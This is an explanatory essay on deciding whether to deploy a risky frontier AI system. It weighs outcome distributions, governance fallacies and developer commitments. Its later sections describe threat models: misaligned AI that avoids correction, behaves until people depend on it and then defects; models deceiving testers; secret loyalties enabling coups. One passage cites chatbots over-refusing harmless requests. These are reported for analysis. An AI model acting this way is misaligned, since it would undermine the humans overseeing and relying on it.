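# Should a Risky AI Be Deployed? Weighing the Full Range of Outcomes Against Not Deploying

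## What is being compared when someone asks whether to deploy a risky AI?

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's safety standard, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Every developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, faces a similar choice with each new model. The system may speed up medicine and science and do much other useful work. It may also deceive its users or help some of them attack other people, and many researchers fear that a more powerful successor could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. To decide well, a developer or government has to weigh all of these possibilities against what would happen if the system were not deployed. People who argue about the decision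 often disagree about facts and values, but sometimes they use the same words to compare different things.

### Five decisions inside the word "deploy"

A developer first decides whether to train a model, which takes large amounts of computing power. Training carries risks even before the model is released. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk to cover a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", according to AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Storage belongs on that list because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, has the model. Developers can also pause training without changing the products they already sell, as OpenAI did for two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an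 era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the general reason that building and testing models in-house becomes riskier as they become more capable.

The next stage is use inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment and defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. It may last a few weeks or the system's whole life. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before the public could try it (Pistillo, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, 2025).

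*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a system with a few hundred users, all of them employees, is safer than one with millions. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and they may let a system read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. A customer's chatbot has none of those permissions. Outsiders also see much less of how a system is used internally. The same underlying model can therefore pose different risks when used within a company than when released to the public.

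Release to selected users and release to everyone are separate decisions too. Stix and colleagues quote the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by 96 experts, which divides external deployment into release to the public and release to private customers. A company can watch a short list of customers closely and cut any of them off. It can also switch off a public service running on its own computers, but it cannot take back weights it has published for anyone to download.

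The largest decision is whether to launch superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at nearly everything. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models this as a single event on a single date. He calls that a simplification because superintelligence might instead arrive through many small advances and deployments. Internal deployment makes this caveat more important. Kwon and Casper describe it as "upstream" of external deployment because companies use their best systems to build the next ones. A company could largely settle whether to launch superintelligence through a series of internal decisions about research tools, none of which looked like a launch.

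A broad definition of deployment suits a comparison of risks better than the one in California's SB 53. Stix and colleagues and Kwon and Casper use the word to mean putting a system to use, whether inside the company, with selected customers or with the public. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, and access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. The act covers extensive internal use separately, so under its definition a company could truthfully say that it had not deployed a model even if its whole research staff relied on it.

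### Never, not yet, or not by this developer

The alternative is just as ambiguous. "Don't deploy it" can mean never deploying it, as in Bostrom's simplest model, which compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. But even prominent opponents may want only a delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

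More often, people who argue against deployment mean "not yet." In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, argued for slowing deployment while the risks remain unaddressed and continuing the research needed to understand them. Bostrom divides the wait for superintelligence into the time until the technology exists and any deliberate pause between then and its use at scale. A person can want the first period to be short and the second to be long, so "for delay" is too vague to describe a position. It also matters what would end the wait, such as a date, a test result or an agreed level of risk. Without any such condition, a delay can become permanent without anyone having chosen that.

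Not deploying can also mean "not by this developer". If a company holds back and a competitor releases something similar three months later, the world gets much the same benefits and dangers under another firm's safeguards. The company's choice changes the marginal risk, which is the risk that its deployment adds to what would exist without it. A government that can bind every developer in its territory faces a different alternative, because its refusal also stops competitors there. Two people who agree on every fact about a model can therefore give different answers about deploying it if one is advising a company and the other a legislature.

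### Two options, two sums

An outcome distribution is a list of the possible results of an option, each with its probability and its value. The option's expected value is the sum of those values, each multiplied by its probability. Because it is an average, it may not equal the value of any single result. For example, a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $50 has an expected value of $5, although it will pay either $50 or nothing.

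Deploying and not deploying each have their own list:

Expected value of deploying = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Expected value of not deploying = q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + … + qₘwₘ

The p's and q's are probabilities, and the v's and w's are the values of the corresponding outcomes. The probabilities in each line add up to one. The two lists can differ in length and content, although some entries, such as a war or a pandemic, will probably appear in both with different probabilities. On this test, deployment is better if the first total is larger.

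People tend to forget the second line, which covers what happens without deployment. Bostrom argues that the choice is "between different risky trajectories", since people in a world without superintelligence go on dying of disease and remain exposed to other dangers. The contents of the line depend on the alternative being considered. For "not yet", it contains the later, hopefully safer deployment and whatever happens during the wait. For "not by this developer", it contains the competitor's deployment, with all the ways that could go wrong.

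Bostrom's go/no-go model compares launching superintelligence with not launching it in almost the simplest possible way. With probability x, launching kills everyone at once, leaving them zero further years of life. With probability 1 − x it succeeds, and medicine then holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. Not launching gives 40 years, roughly what the average person alive today has left. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. The 40 is already an average over every way in which people now die, but the 1,400 assumes success, so Bostrom has to multiply it by the chance of success before comparing the two. The model includes only two outcomes of launching and leaves out others, such as a superintelligence that works perfectly but serves only the people who own it.

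It is easy to forget to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that deployment is equally likely to be worth 100 or −60, and that not deploying is worth 30 on average. Someone who compares 100 with 30 will conclude that deployment is better by 70, but its average value is 20, so it is worse by 10. Opponents of deployment can make the same mistake in reverse by comparing human extinction with an ordinary year in the present. Bostrom makes a related criticism of writers who liken AI development to Russian roulette, since a person who declines to play roulette is perfectly safe. He prefers the comparison with a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who may die in surgery but will die of the disease without it.

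### Probabilities for something that has never happened

A claim that the risk of AI catastrophe is 10 percent is usually read as stating a degree of belief, because no such catastrophe has happened and its probability can't be estimated the way insurers estimate that of a house fire, by counting past cases. The person who makes the claim thinks catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one black ball from an urn of ten, and should make the same effort to avoid either outcome if the stakes are equal.

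Such a number is a judgement, but some judgements are better than others. Probabilities over a complete list of outcomes must add up to one, which rules out many casual opinions. They should also change when new evidence arrives. A forecaster's record on questions that get settled, such as elections or the results of safety tests, gives other people some reason to trust or discount the forecaster's other predictions, though skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction.

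One of Bostrom's later models shows how evidence can justify a large change in the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and how little evidence can lie behind the starting figure. He supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the first system capable of superintelligence will be. The chance of catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and he gives each value equal weight, so the average is 50 percent. That figure follows from the list and the equal weights, which he adopted to keep the model manageable, rather than from observing any AI. He then adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Passing one test lowers the average from 50 percent to about 20, even if nobody has improved the system, because the most dangerous systems would almost certainly have failed.

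When the evidence is thin, many decision theorists prefer a range to a single figure. The comparison of the two sums is then robust only if the same option is better across the whole range.

### One scale for unlike outcomes

The sums also need values, all in the same unit. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year of illness as some fraction. Bostrom adapts the idea to AI, with one quality weight for life before superintelligence and another for life after it. Deaths from cancer, deaths from a hostile AI and extra years from better medicine can then all be measured in the same unit. The choice of zero on this scale doesn't affect the comparison, as long as both sums use the same one.

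A legal threshold cannot be used to compare how bad different catastrophes would be. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. This puts a large industrial accident in the same class as human extinction, though it may be a sensible trigger for reporting duties.

QALYs have their own problems with outcomes in which most people survive. Suppose a small group uses AI to rule permanently over everyone else. Someone has to decide, without guidance from medicine, whether a year under that regime is worth 0.8 of an ordinary year, 0.2, or less than nothing. Leaving the outcome out because it is hard to value amounts to treating it as no worse than ordinary life. A plain count of years also implies that a life of 1,400 years is worth exactly 35 times a life of 40. Bostrom himself doubts that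 most people feel this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

### Whose lives count

Finally, the value of an outcome depends on whose interests are counted. Bostrom distinguishes two views. The person-affecting view counts the interests of people who already exist and gives no weight to creating new ones. The impersonal view also counts the interests of people whose existence depends on the decision.

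Extinction is a much larger loss on the impersonal view than on the person-affecting view. The person-affecting view counts only the years of life that people now alive would lose. With about eight billion people and Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years, that is 320 billion years. The impersonal view also counts the lives of everyone who would have been born later. If humanity would otherwise have lasted another 10,000 years at its present size (a figure invented for illustration), the loss is 80 trillion years, or 250 times as much. On these figures, a 1 percent chance of extinction is a greater expected loss on the impersonal view than certain extinction is on the person-affecting view.

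How much harm waiting does also depends on whose lives are counted. Someone who counts only existing people has to weigh each year of delay against the deaths that a successful superintelligence might have prevented that year. Those deaths are a small part of the total for someone who counts all possible future people. Bostrom showed in 2003 that on this second view even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's prospects. In his 2026 paper, he adopts the first view, called the person-affecting view, and leaves the other for later work, so his case for moving fairly soon applies to readers who share that view.

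The impersonal view can also favour deployment, because humanity could go extinct whether or not the AI is deployed. Bostrom expects a well-behaved superintelligence to help protect humanity from other threats, such as new bioweapons. If deployment lowered the total chance of extinction, all the future lives at stake would count in favour of deploying.

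## Why judge a deployment by its likely outcomes and not by its intended design?

A company that wants to release a powerful AI system usually describes how the system and the rules around it are supposed to work. In this intended design, the model follows its instructions, the safeguards stop people from misusing it, and the company and its regulators act responsibly. This is often the most likely outcome, but a decision to deploy should also account for the others, because a small probability of a very bad result can outweigh a large probability of a good one.

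### A deployment that will probably go well

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new frontier system. Its advisers expect one of four results if it says yes. The system may work as designed. Narrow interests may capture it, so that it works but most of the benefits go to its owners and their allies. The people who control it may abuse it by using it against others. Or the result may be catastrophic, with mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. If the government says no, life will probably keep improving slowly, but there is some chance of a disaster, such as a pandemic, that the system would have helped prevent. The values and probabilities below are invented for illustration.

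| Option | Result | Value | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Works as designed | +100 | 60% | +60 |
| Deploy | Captured by narrow interests | +20 | 25% | +5 |
| Deploy | Abusive | −200 | 10% | −20 |
| Deploy | Catastrophic | −1,000 | 5% | −50 |
| **Deploy** | **Expected value** | | | **−5** |
| Don't deploy | Slow improvement | +10 | 90% | +9 |
| Don't deploy | Disaster the system would have helped prevent | −40 | 10% | −4 |
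| **Don't deploy** | **Expected value** | | | **+5** |

A minister who judges the system by its design compares 100 with 5 and approves deployment. The minister will probably be pleased afterwards, because deploying has an 85 percent chance of a better result than anything available without it. But on average deploying is worth −5, which is 10 worse than not deploying. The 5 percent chance of catastrophe lowers the average by 50 points, almost as much as the 60 percent chance of success raises it.

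The answer is very sensitive to that 5 percent. Let c be the probability of catastrophe, and keep the probabilities of capture and abuse fixed, so that "works as designed" gets the remaining 0.65 − c. Then:

Expected value of deploying = 100(0.65 − c) + 5 − 20 − 1,000c = 50 − 1,100c

Each percentage point of probability that moves from "works as designed" to "catastrophic" lowers the expected value of deploying by 11 points. At a 3 percent risk of catastrophe, deploying is worth +17 and is clearly the better option. Deploying and not deploying have equal expected value when 50 − 1,100c = 5, where c is the probability of catastrophe. This break-even risk is about 4.1 percent. Two advisers who put the risk at 3 and 5 percent would therefore give opposite advice even if they agreed about everything else, and nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

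Other entries can change the answer too. With the risk of catastrophe back at 5 percent, the options would also tie if better safeguards cut the chance of abuse from 10 percent to about 6.7 percent and the system worked as designed in those cases instead. With abuse back at 10 percent, they would tie if the chance of disaster without the system were 30 percent instead of 10, because not deploying would then be worth −5, the same as deploying.

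### Comparing a real thing with an ideal one

The economist Harold Demsetz called the minister's mistake the "nirvana approach" in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). According to the passage quoted in *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), people who take this approach look for gaps between an ideal and an existing arrangement, and if they find any, conclude that the existing one is inefficient. Demsetz preferred to compare arrangements that could really exist and pick the one that copes best with the problem.

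Demsetz was criticizing the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that a free-enterprise economy invests too little in invention, so the government or some other body that doesn't seek profit would have to pay for it. Demsetz replied that if Arrow studied only the market, he could not know whether the government would do better. In the speech *Alligators in Nirvana*, Peirce, a US financial regulator, illustrates the point with a story from another economist, George Stigler. The judge of an opera competition hears the first of two singers make some mistakes and gives the prize to the second without hearing him.

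Demsetz divided the mistake into three fallacies, which the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) sets out with long quotations. The "grass is always greener" fallacy, which the judge commits, is to assume that an alternative must be better because the present arrangement has faults. The "fallacy of the free lunch" is to treat the absence of something useful as a failure without asking what it would cost to provide. Arrow had complained that inventors could not pass enough of their risk on to other people. Demsetz answered that contracts for doing so are expensive to arrange, and that an economy loses nothing by lacking them if they cost more than they are worth. The "people could be different" fallacy is to count ordinary human behaviour as a defect of one arrangement, as though another could avoid it. For example, Arrow thought private insurance falls short partly because insured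 people take less care. Demsetz thought this was a cost like any other, comparable to the tendency of employees to shirk when nobody is watching, which is a problem for governments too.

Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds all three fallacies in proposals to regulate AI. Some writers point to machine errors and conclude that humans should oversee AI, without checking whether human oversight improves the decisions. Others want the government to license or audit AI models because companies care about profit, but say little about the government's own lack of expertise and speed. Zhang's example of the free lunch fallacy is a 2023 Chinese rule on generative AI, which he reads as demanding zero risk and which he expects to make chatbots refuse many harmless requests. His examples of the fallacy that people could be different are proposals to hold AI to standards of truthfulness and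 transparency that humans don't meet. He asks lawmakers to compare each proposal with the status quo, account for its drawbacks, and base it on how people and AI systems really behave.

Zhang aims his test at regulators, but it applies equally well to a developer's plans. A company commits the first fallacy if it compares a world without its system, including the deaths from cancer, with a world in which the system works as designed. Free lunches are common in such plans because safeguards have drawbacks. Testing takes months, filters turn away paying customers, and monitoring uses computing power that the company could sell. A company that promises thorough safeguards and an early release at full capability has probably left something out. And many plans would work only if people were different, with users who didn't look for ways around the filters, owners who didn't use the system against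 their rivals, and officials who didn't demand it for surveillance.

Zhang's own confidence in companies needs the same scrutiny. He writes that AI companies under enough market pressure will keep making their systems safer voluntarily. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers from a chatbot, and he says that self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement. But customers can't easily tell whether a chatbot would help someone else make a weapon, and they may not change supplier if it would. Demsetz, who criticized the nirvana approach, seems to have taken it himself. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, says that Demsetz's well-known article on private property, published two years before that criticism, is a perfect example of the approach.

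Opponents of deployment can commit these fallacies as well. If they compare AI as companies would really use it with a worldwide ban that every government obeys, they favor the ban without examining how it would work in practice. Not deploying could also lead to a ban that some governments secretly break, and that outcome needs its own probability.

The intended design is still useful. As Peirce points out, Demsetz accepted that an ideal can serve as a standard for measuring real alternatives. Testers can use a clear statement of what a system should do to decide what counts as a failure, but not to predict how often failures will happen.

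### Planning for knaves

Hume's eighteenth-century essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* repeats a maxim of political writers that anyone designing a system of government should suppose every man to be "a knave", with no aim but his private interest. Otherwise people's liberty depends on their rulers' good will, which Hume regarded as no security at all. He admitted it was strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" but "false in fact", since most people are not knaves. Part of his explanation was that honour restrains individuals more than groups, because a man who does something shameful for his party can count on its approval. The same is presumably true of companies and government departments, where someone who would never lie for personal gain may lie for the organisation.

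Hume's maxim is about designing safeguards and shouldn't be used to estimate probabilities. Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, give the example of a person who wants a house built. The person first asks about the reputations of local builders and wouldn't hire one who seemed likely to cheat. After choosing a builder, the person may still pay a lawyer to write a contract that assumes the builder is a rogue, because the contract is meant to protect against that case. In the same way, a developer should build its safeguards for the worst people who might control or use the system. But a government deciding whether to allow the system needs to know how likely such people are to get control of it. If it assumed abuse, it would have to ban most useful technologies.

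Brennan and Buchanan also think that anyone comparing institutions, even someone indifferent to risk, should give bad rulers more weight than their share of all rulers, because harm grows faster than misconduct. They imagine that half of all monopolists charge the price that maximises their profit, while the other half charge the competitive price out of public spirit. A monopolist's high price reduces sales, and with a straight-line demand curve the loss to society rises with the square of the shortfall in sales. The average shortfall is half the maximum, which would produce a quarter of the maximum loss. But the average loss is half the maximum, because half the monopolists cause the maximum loss and the rest cause none. An analyst who pictured one monopolist with the average shortfall would therefore underestimate the harm by half. To get the right answer, the analyst would have to picture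 a considerably greedier monopolist, who causes about 71 percent of the maximum shortfall.

An AI that gives its controllers great power over other people could easily have the same feature. A forecast built around one typical chief executive or president would then be too optimistic. The outcome distribution avoids this by listing abuse as a separate outcome, with its own probability and large negative value. If those estimates are honest, they already include the extra harm that the worst rulers do, and adding a further penalty would count that harm twice.

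The probability on that line still needs to be estimated carefully. Brennan and Buchanan compare political office to a monopoly sold at auction, where the highest bidder is likely to be whoever plans to exploit it most. Positions of power attract people who want power. If Brennan and Buchanan are right, the share of ruthless people in the general population is a poor guide to the chance that a ruthless person will end up in charge of a very powerful AI. Judging the present owners' characters is not enough either, since someone else may later buy the company, win an election or steal the model.

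Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One*, describe what happens when the designers of institutions guess wrong about people. Rules written for angels fail badly if people turn out to be knaves, while the opposite mistake may lose some efficiency. This asymmetry favours strong safeguards, but the lost efficiency still matters, because with AI it might mean that medicines arrive years late.

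Farrant and Paganelli also object that Buchanan, who wants constitutional rules to restrain knaves, implicitly relies on angels to write and enforce them. This matters for AI because developers often describe a safeguard and take for granted the people who will operate it. A safety committee can lose its independence, and a government agency can want the system for itself. On their reading, Hume avoided this problem by setting one selfish interest against another. For instance, the House of Commons could have taken all power from the king, but many of its members wanted jobs that only he could give them. On this view, an AI safeguard is more believable if the people who run it gain from finding faults.

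### Can a developer rely on its own good behaviour?

A developer's plan can fail because of the developer's own later choices, as well as other people's misconduct. For example, the developer might not stop a release after a bad test result, even though it planned to and could still choose to. Philosophers have argued about a smaller version of this problem since the 1970s.

Holly Smith introduced the standard case, Professor Procrastinate, in 1978. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper the student will present when applying for jobs. The student will get a first-rate job offer if the professor agrees and writes the comments, a second-rate offer if she declines and the student asks someone less helpful, and no offer if she agrees but never writes them. The professor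 is able to write the comments, but she would not write them if she agreed to.

PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes cases in which doing something well is best, not doing it is second best, doing it badly is worst, and the person asked to do it would do it badly. Actualists say that she should decline, because they judge an action partly by what the person would actually do afterwards. Possibilists say that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she could follow. Deployment fits this pattern if a developer could release a system carefully, with great benefits, but would cut corners once the money started coming in.

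Cohen and Timmerman (2023) explain in *Probabilism* that both views have an awkward consequence. Under possibilism, Procrastinate ought to take a step that will lead to the worst result, while under actualism she escapes a duty because she is the sort of person who would neglect it. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, whose 1986 article made the case famous, were actualists who thought that she ought to say no and also that she ought to say yes and then write. She can't do both, but they reply, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that if she did say yes and write, the reason for saying no would disappear, because it would no longer be true that she wouldn't write.

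Timmerman has also argued that there are two kinds of "ought". The practical kind takes people's failings into account and may require someone to do a wrong thing now to avoid doing something worse later. This seems right for AI developers. A company that would cut corners ought not to deploy its system for that reason, but it still deserves blame for being that kind of company.

The puzzle is about Procrastinate's own duties. A student who knows Procrastinate's habits and is deciding whom to ask for comments should ask someone else. A legislature deciding whether a company may deploy is in the student's position. It can't carry out the deployment for the company, so it has to go by what the company is likely to do.

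In most real cases nobody knows for certain what a person or company will do later. Cohen and Timmerman suggest weighing future conduct by its probability, and they use an example to show why the stakes matter too. A doctor can cure a patient with two injections, but the first does harm without the second. If the first injection alone would kill the patient, and the cure is only slightly better than staying ill, a doctor who might not give the second injection shouldn't start. But if the patient will die tomorrow without treatment, the doctor should start, since an unfinished treatment is hardly worse than none. Cohen and Timmerman defend using probabilities by claiming that there is no fact yet about what a person with free will is going to do. A decision-maker needn't accept this claim, because uncertainty is reason enough to use probabilities.

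Bostrom's heart patient, who will die without surgery, is close to the second of these patients, while a world that could carry on fairly well without a new AI system is closer to the first. So how much trust a developer needs depends on what would happen if it didn't deploy the system.

Decision theorists also distinguish three ways of planning around one's own future behaviour. A naive planner picks the plan that looks best now and assumes she will carry it out. A sophisticated planner predicts what she will do at each later stage, discards any plan she would abandon, and picks the best of the rest. A resolute planner sticks to her plan when tempted to change, because she has adopted it. Ulysses is the usual example of a sophisticated planner. He knew the Sirens' song would make him steer onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. A naive or a resolute Ulysses would have stayed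 untied and planned to ignore the song, but only the resolute one would have succeeded.

The mast matters because sophisticated planners can predict their later choices and also change the options they will have. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals* describes an author who wants to get up early and uses a rule to stop his late-night self from spoiling the plan. A developer can do something similar by giving outsiders the power to stop a release, as long as it can't take that power back.

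Companies that promise to behave well usually present themselves as resolute, which can be reasonable. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) discusses "happy cases", in which people correctly predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. Someone may decide to adopt a child or expose wrongdoing at work partly because they are confident that their resolve will hold. Hieronymi also suggests that we are entitled to rely on our own decisions until something shows us wrong. For example, a person who decides to go for a walk doesn't first need to check how often they have kept such decisions.

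But Hieronymi also separates the reasons for doing something from the evidence that one will do it. The dangers of a faulty model give a company reason to withdraw it, but they aren't evidence that the company will do so when a competitor is about to overtake it. A company is also less entitled than a person to rely on its own decisions, because the executives who make a promise may have left by the time it becomes expensive to keep. In some of Hieronymi's examples, people learn how they will behave from a friend or therapist who knows them well. Similarly, outsiders who have watched a company under pressure may be better judges of whether it will keep its promises than the company is. A developer may therefore factor in its own later good conduct, but only at the probability that its record and situation support.

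### Are the odds fixed?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk from AI depends on what people do. He rejects the idea that AI development has a fixed chance of ending in disaster, which he compares to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice." Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. Whether humans lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back if something looks wrong. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

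He is right that the dice are a poor comparison. Hieronymi describes a person with a genetic condition that has a 30 percent chance of becoming fatal, whatever the person does. The only sensible response is to plan around that risk. AI is different because the people who estimate its dangers can often reduce them, so the 5 percent in the table should not be read as fixed.

It is less clear how far they can reduce the dangers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. But he complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Whether this holds for systems much more capable than their makers is an open technical question. Even very careful developers may be unable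 to make the risk small.

Even so, suppose Amodei is correct that the right choices can make the risk very small. Then "deploy" is too vague to have an expected value, because each way of building and releasing the system is a separate option. Deploying with strong safeguards and deploying with weak ones have different outcome distributions, and both need to be compared with not deploying. Amodei's claim is about what developers could do, which is what possibilists care about. To calculate the expected value, we also need to know how likely developers are to make those choices and keep making them.

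Extending the earlier example shows how much this matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer promises safeguards that would lower the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 1 percent. By the formula above, deploying would then be worth 50 − 11 = +39, far better than the +5 for not deploying. But suppose that the developer may drop the safeguards under pressure after it has come to depend on the system, and that the risk would then be 8 percent, since it would be using the system in ways that only the safeguards had made safe. In that case deploying is worth 50 − 88 = −38. If r is the probability that the developer keeps its promise:

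Expected value of deploying with promised safeguards = 39r − 38(1 − r)

This is greater than 5 only if r is above about 56 percent. If r is 70 percent, the overall risk of catastrophe is 3.1 percent and deploying is worth about +16. If the promise has only a 50 percent chance of being kept, the overall risk is 4.5 percent and the developer shouldn't deploy, even though the plan as written has a risk of only 1 percent.

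The safeguards will also have drawbacks. If they make the working system slower or less useful, so that success is worth 90 instead of 100 while they last, the value of deploying with a kept promise falls from 39 to 32.6. The developer then has to be at least 61 percent likely to keep its promise. The lost value also gives the developer a motive to break it.

A promise to stop if AI proves too dangerous protects people only if the developer notices the danger in time and then stops. If the developer had an 80 percent chance of noticing in time, and an 80 percent chance of stopping once it had noticed, the promise would work 64 percent of the time. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, while Mowshowitz says that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself and sometimes doesn't. A record like that suggests that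 the chance of stopping is somewhere between zero and one, and people will disagree about where. Binding legislation, which Amodei supports, would make that chance depend less on the company's character, because the company couldn't waive the law.

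## Which abusive and catastrophic outcomes count, and how likely are they?

The minister's table had one line for abuse and one for catastrophe, with invented probabilities of 10 and 5 percent. In a real decision, someone has to work out what belongs on each line, because a coup and an engineered epidemic have different causes and call for different safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates how a disaster starts from how it ends. It might start with an AI system that pursues the wrong aims, a person who misuses one, or companies that cut corners to compete. It might end in human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose any realistic way to influence where civilisation is going, even if they still live long, comfortable lives.

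### What could go wrong

Much of the public debate is about takeover by a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers or users did not want. Such a system need not be conscious or hostile. Almost any ambitious aim gives it a reason to stay switched on, gather resources and avoid correction, because these help it succeed. A system that plans well might therefore behave until people depend on it, and then stop cooperating. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each later step needs its own evidence. The harm has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and for extinction even remote populations have to die. Evidence that a model deceives its testers supports only the early steps.

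Takeover is more likely than extinction by takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people now living would die on average, and humanity would have a 25 percent chance of dying out within 300 years. His estimate came up in the online discussion of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, where another participant put the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent. Together these figures imply a roughly 9 percent chance that AI takes over within ten years and humanity then dies out within 300 years. They also imply a roughly 26 percent chance of a takeover without extinction in that period, which an estimate of extinction risk alone would leave out.

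A perfectly obedient system can be dangerous too. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, and the plot can fail if they refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group controlling the systems would need far fewer willing people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined this danger in their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups. The plotters might be a head of government who replaces officials with software, or executives whose company is far ahead of its competitors. An insider might also train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Tests for misalignment could easily miss a planned coup, because the system would be doing what the people controlling it wanted.

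Authoritarian rule can also come about without a coup, when an elected government gradually disables its opponents. AI matters here mainly because it could make such a regime last. Dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, when soldiers changed sides, or when the regime couldn't find out who was plotting against it. AI could watch everyone cheaply and staff a police force that never defects, and a ruler could instruct it to keep enforcing his rules after his death. A regime that lasts as long as civilisation belongs in the same class of outcomes as extinction, while one that lasts 30 years is terrible but less severe.

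People could also lose control without anyone taking it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a danger that comes from several parts of society "each individually moving away from human influence and control". Governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need their work, ideas and consent. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) discuss the argument that strikes, consumer choice and votes may lose their force as AI replaces what people provide. Every step could look sensible at the time. A company that kept human managers might lose business to one that didn't, and a ministry might get better results by taking a model's advice. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegating decisions is not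 disempowerment as long as people can take them back. The danger is hard to include in a decision about any single deployment because each deployment contributes so little to it.

Criminals, terrorists and hostile states could cause mass harm without controlling a government or an AI company. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a major epidemic caused by humans. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain capabilities. If those risks stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 percent and 14 percent respectively. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the experts did not expect the capabilities before 2030, but newer research indicates that models already have some of them. The experts also thought that safeguards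 on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the risk back close to 0.3 percent a year.

Some lasting outcomes could be worse than extinction. A cruel ruler or an indifferent AI system might keep people alive in inescapable misery. If digital minds can suffer, someone might create enormous numbers of them and treat them badly. Rival AI systems might threaten terrible things to get their way and then carry out the threats. Years of torment can count as negative value, and there's no obvious limit to how many there might be, so even a very small probability of such outcomes could matter a lot when outcomes are weighed together. Researchers have hardly begun to estimate that probability. Saeri and colleagues included harm to AI systems among the risks in their study, but their experts interpreted the questions so differently that the team left the answers out of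 its main charts.

### Numbers from surveys and forecasters

The best-known estimate dates from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. A decision-maker who finds all the respondents equally credible should use the mean to calculate expected value, because the median would be the same whether the most worried researchers said 10 percent or 90.

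O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, published what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and received 4,260 responses in June and July 2024. They think asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, so they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent of those who answered named existential risk, while 4 percent named alignment and control and 10.6 percent named malicious use, the most common answer. In a separate question, 87 percent of respondents said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

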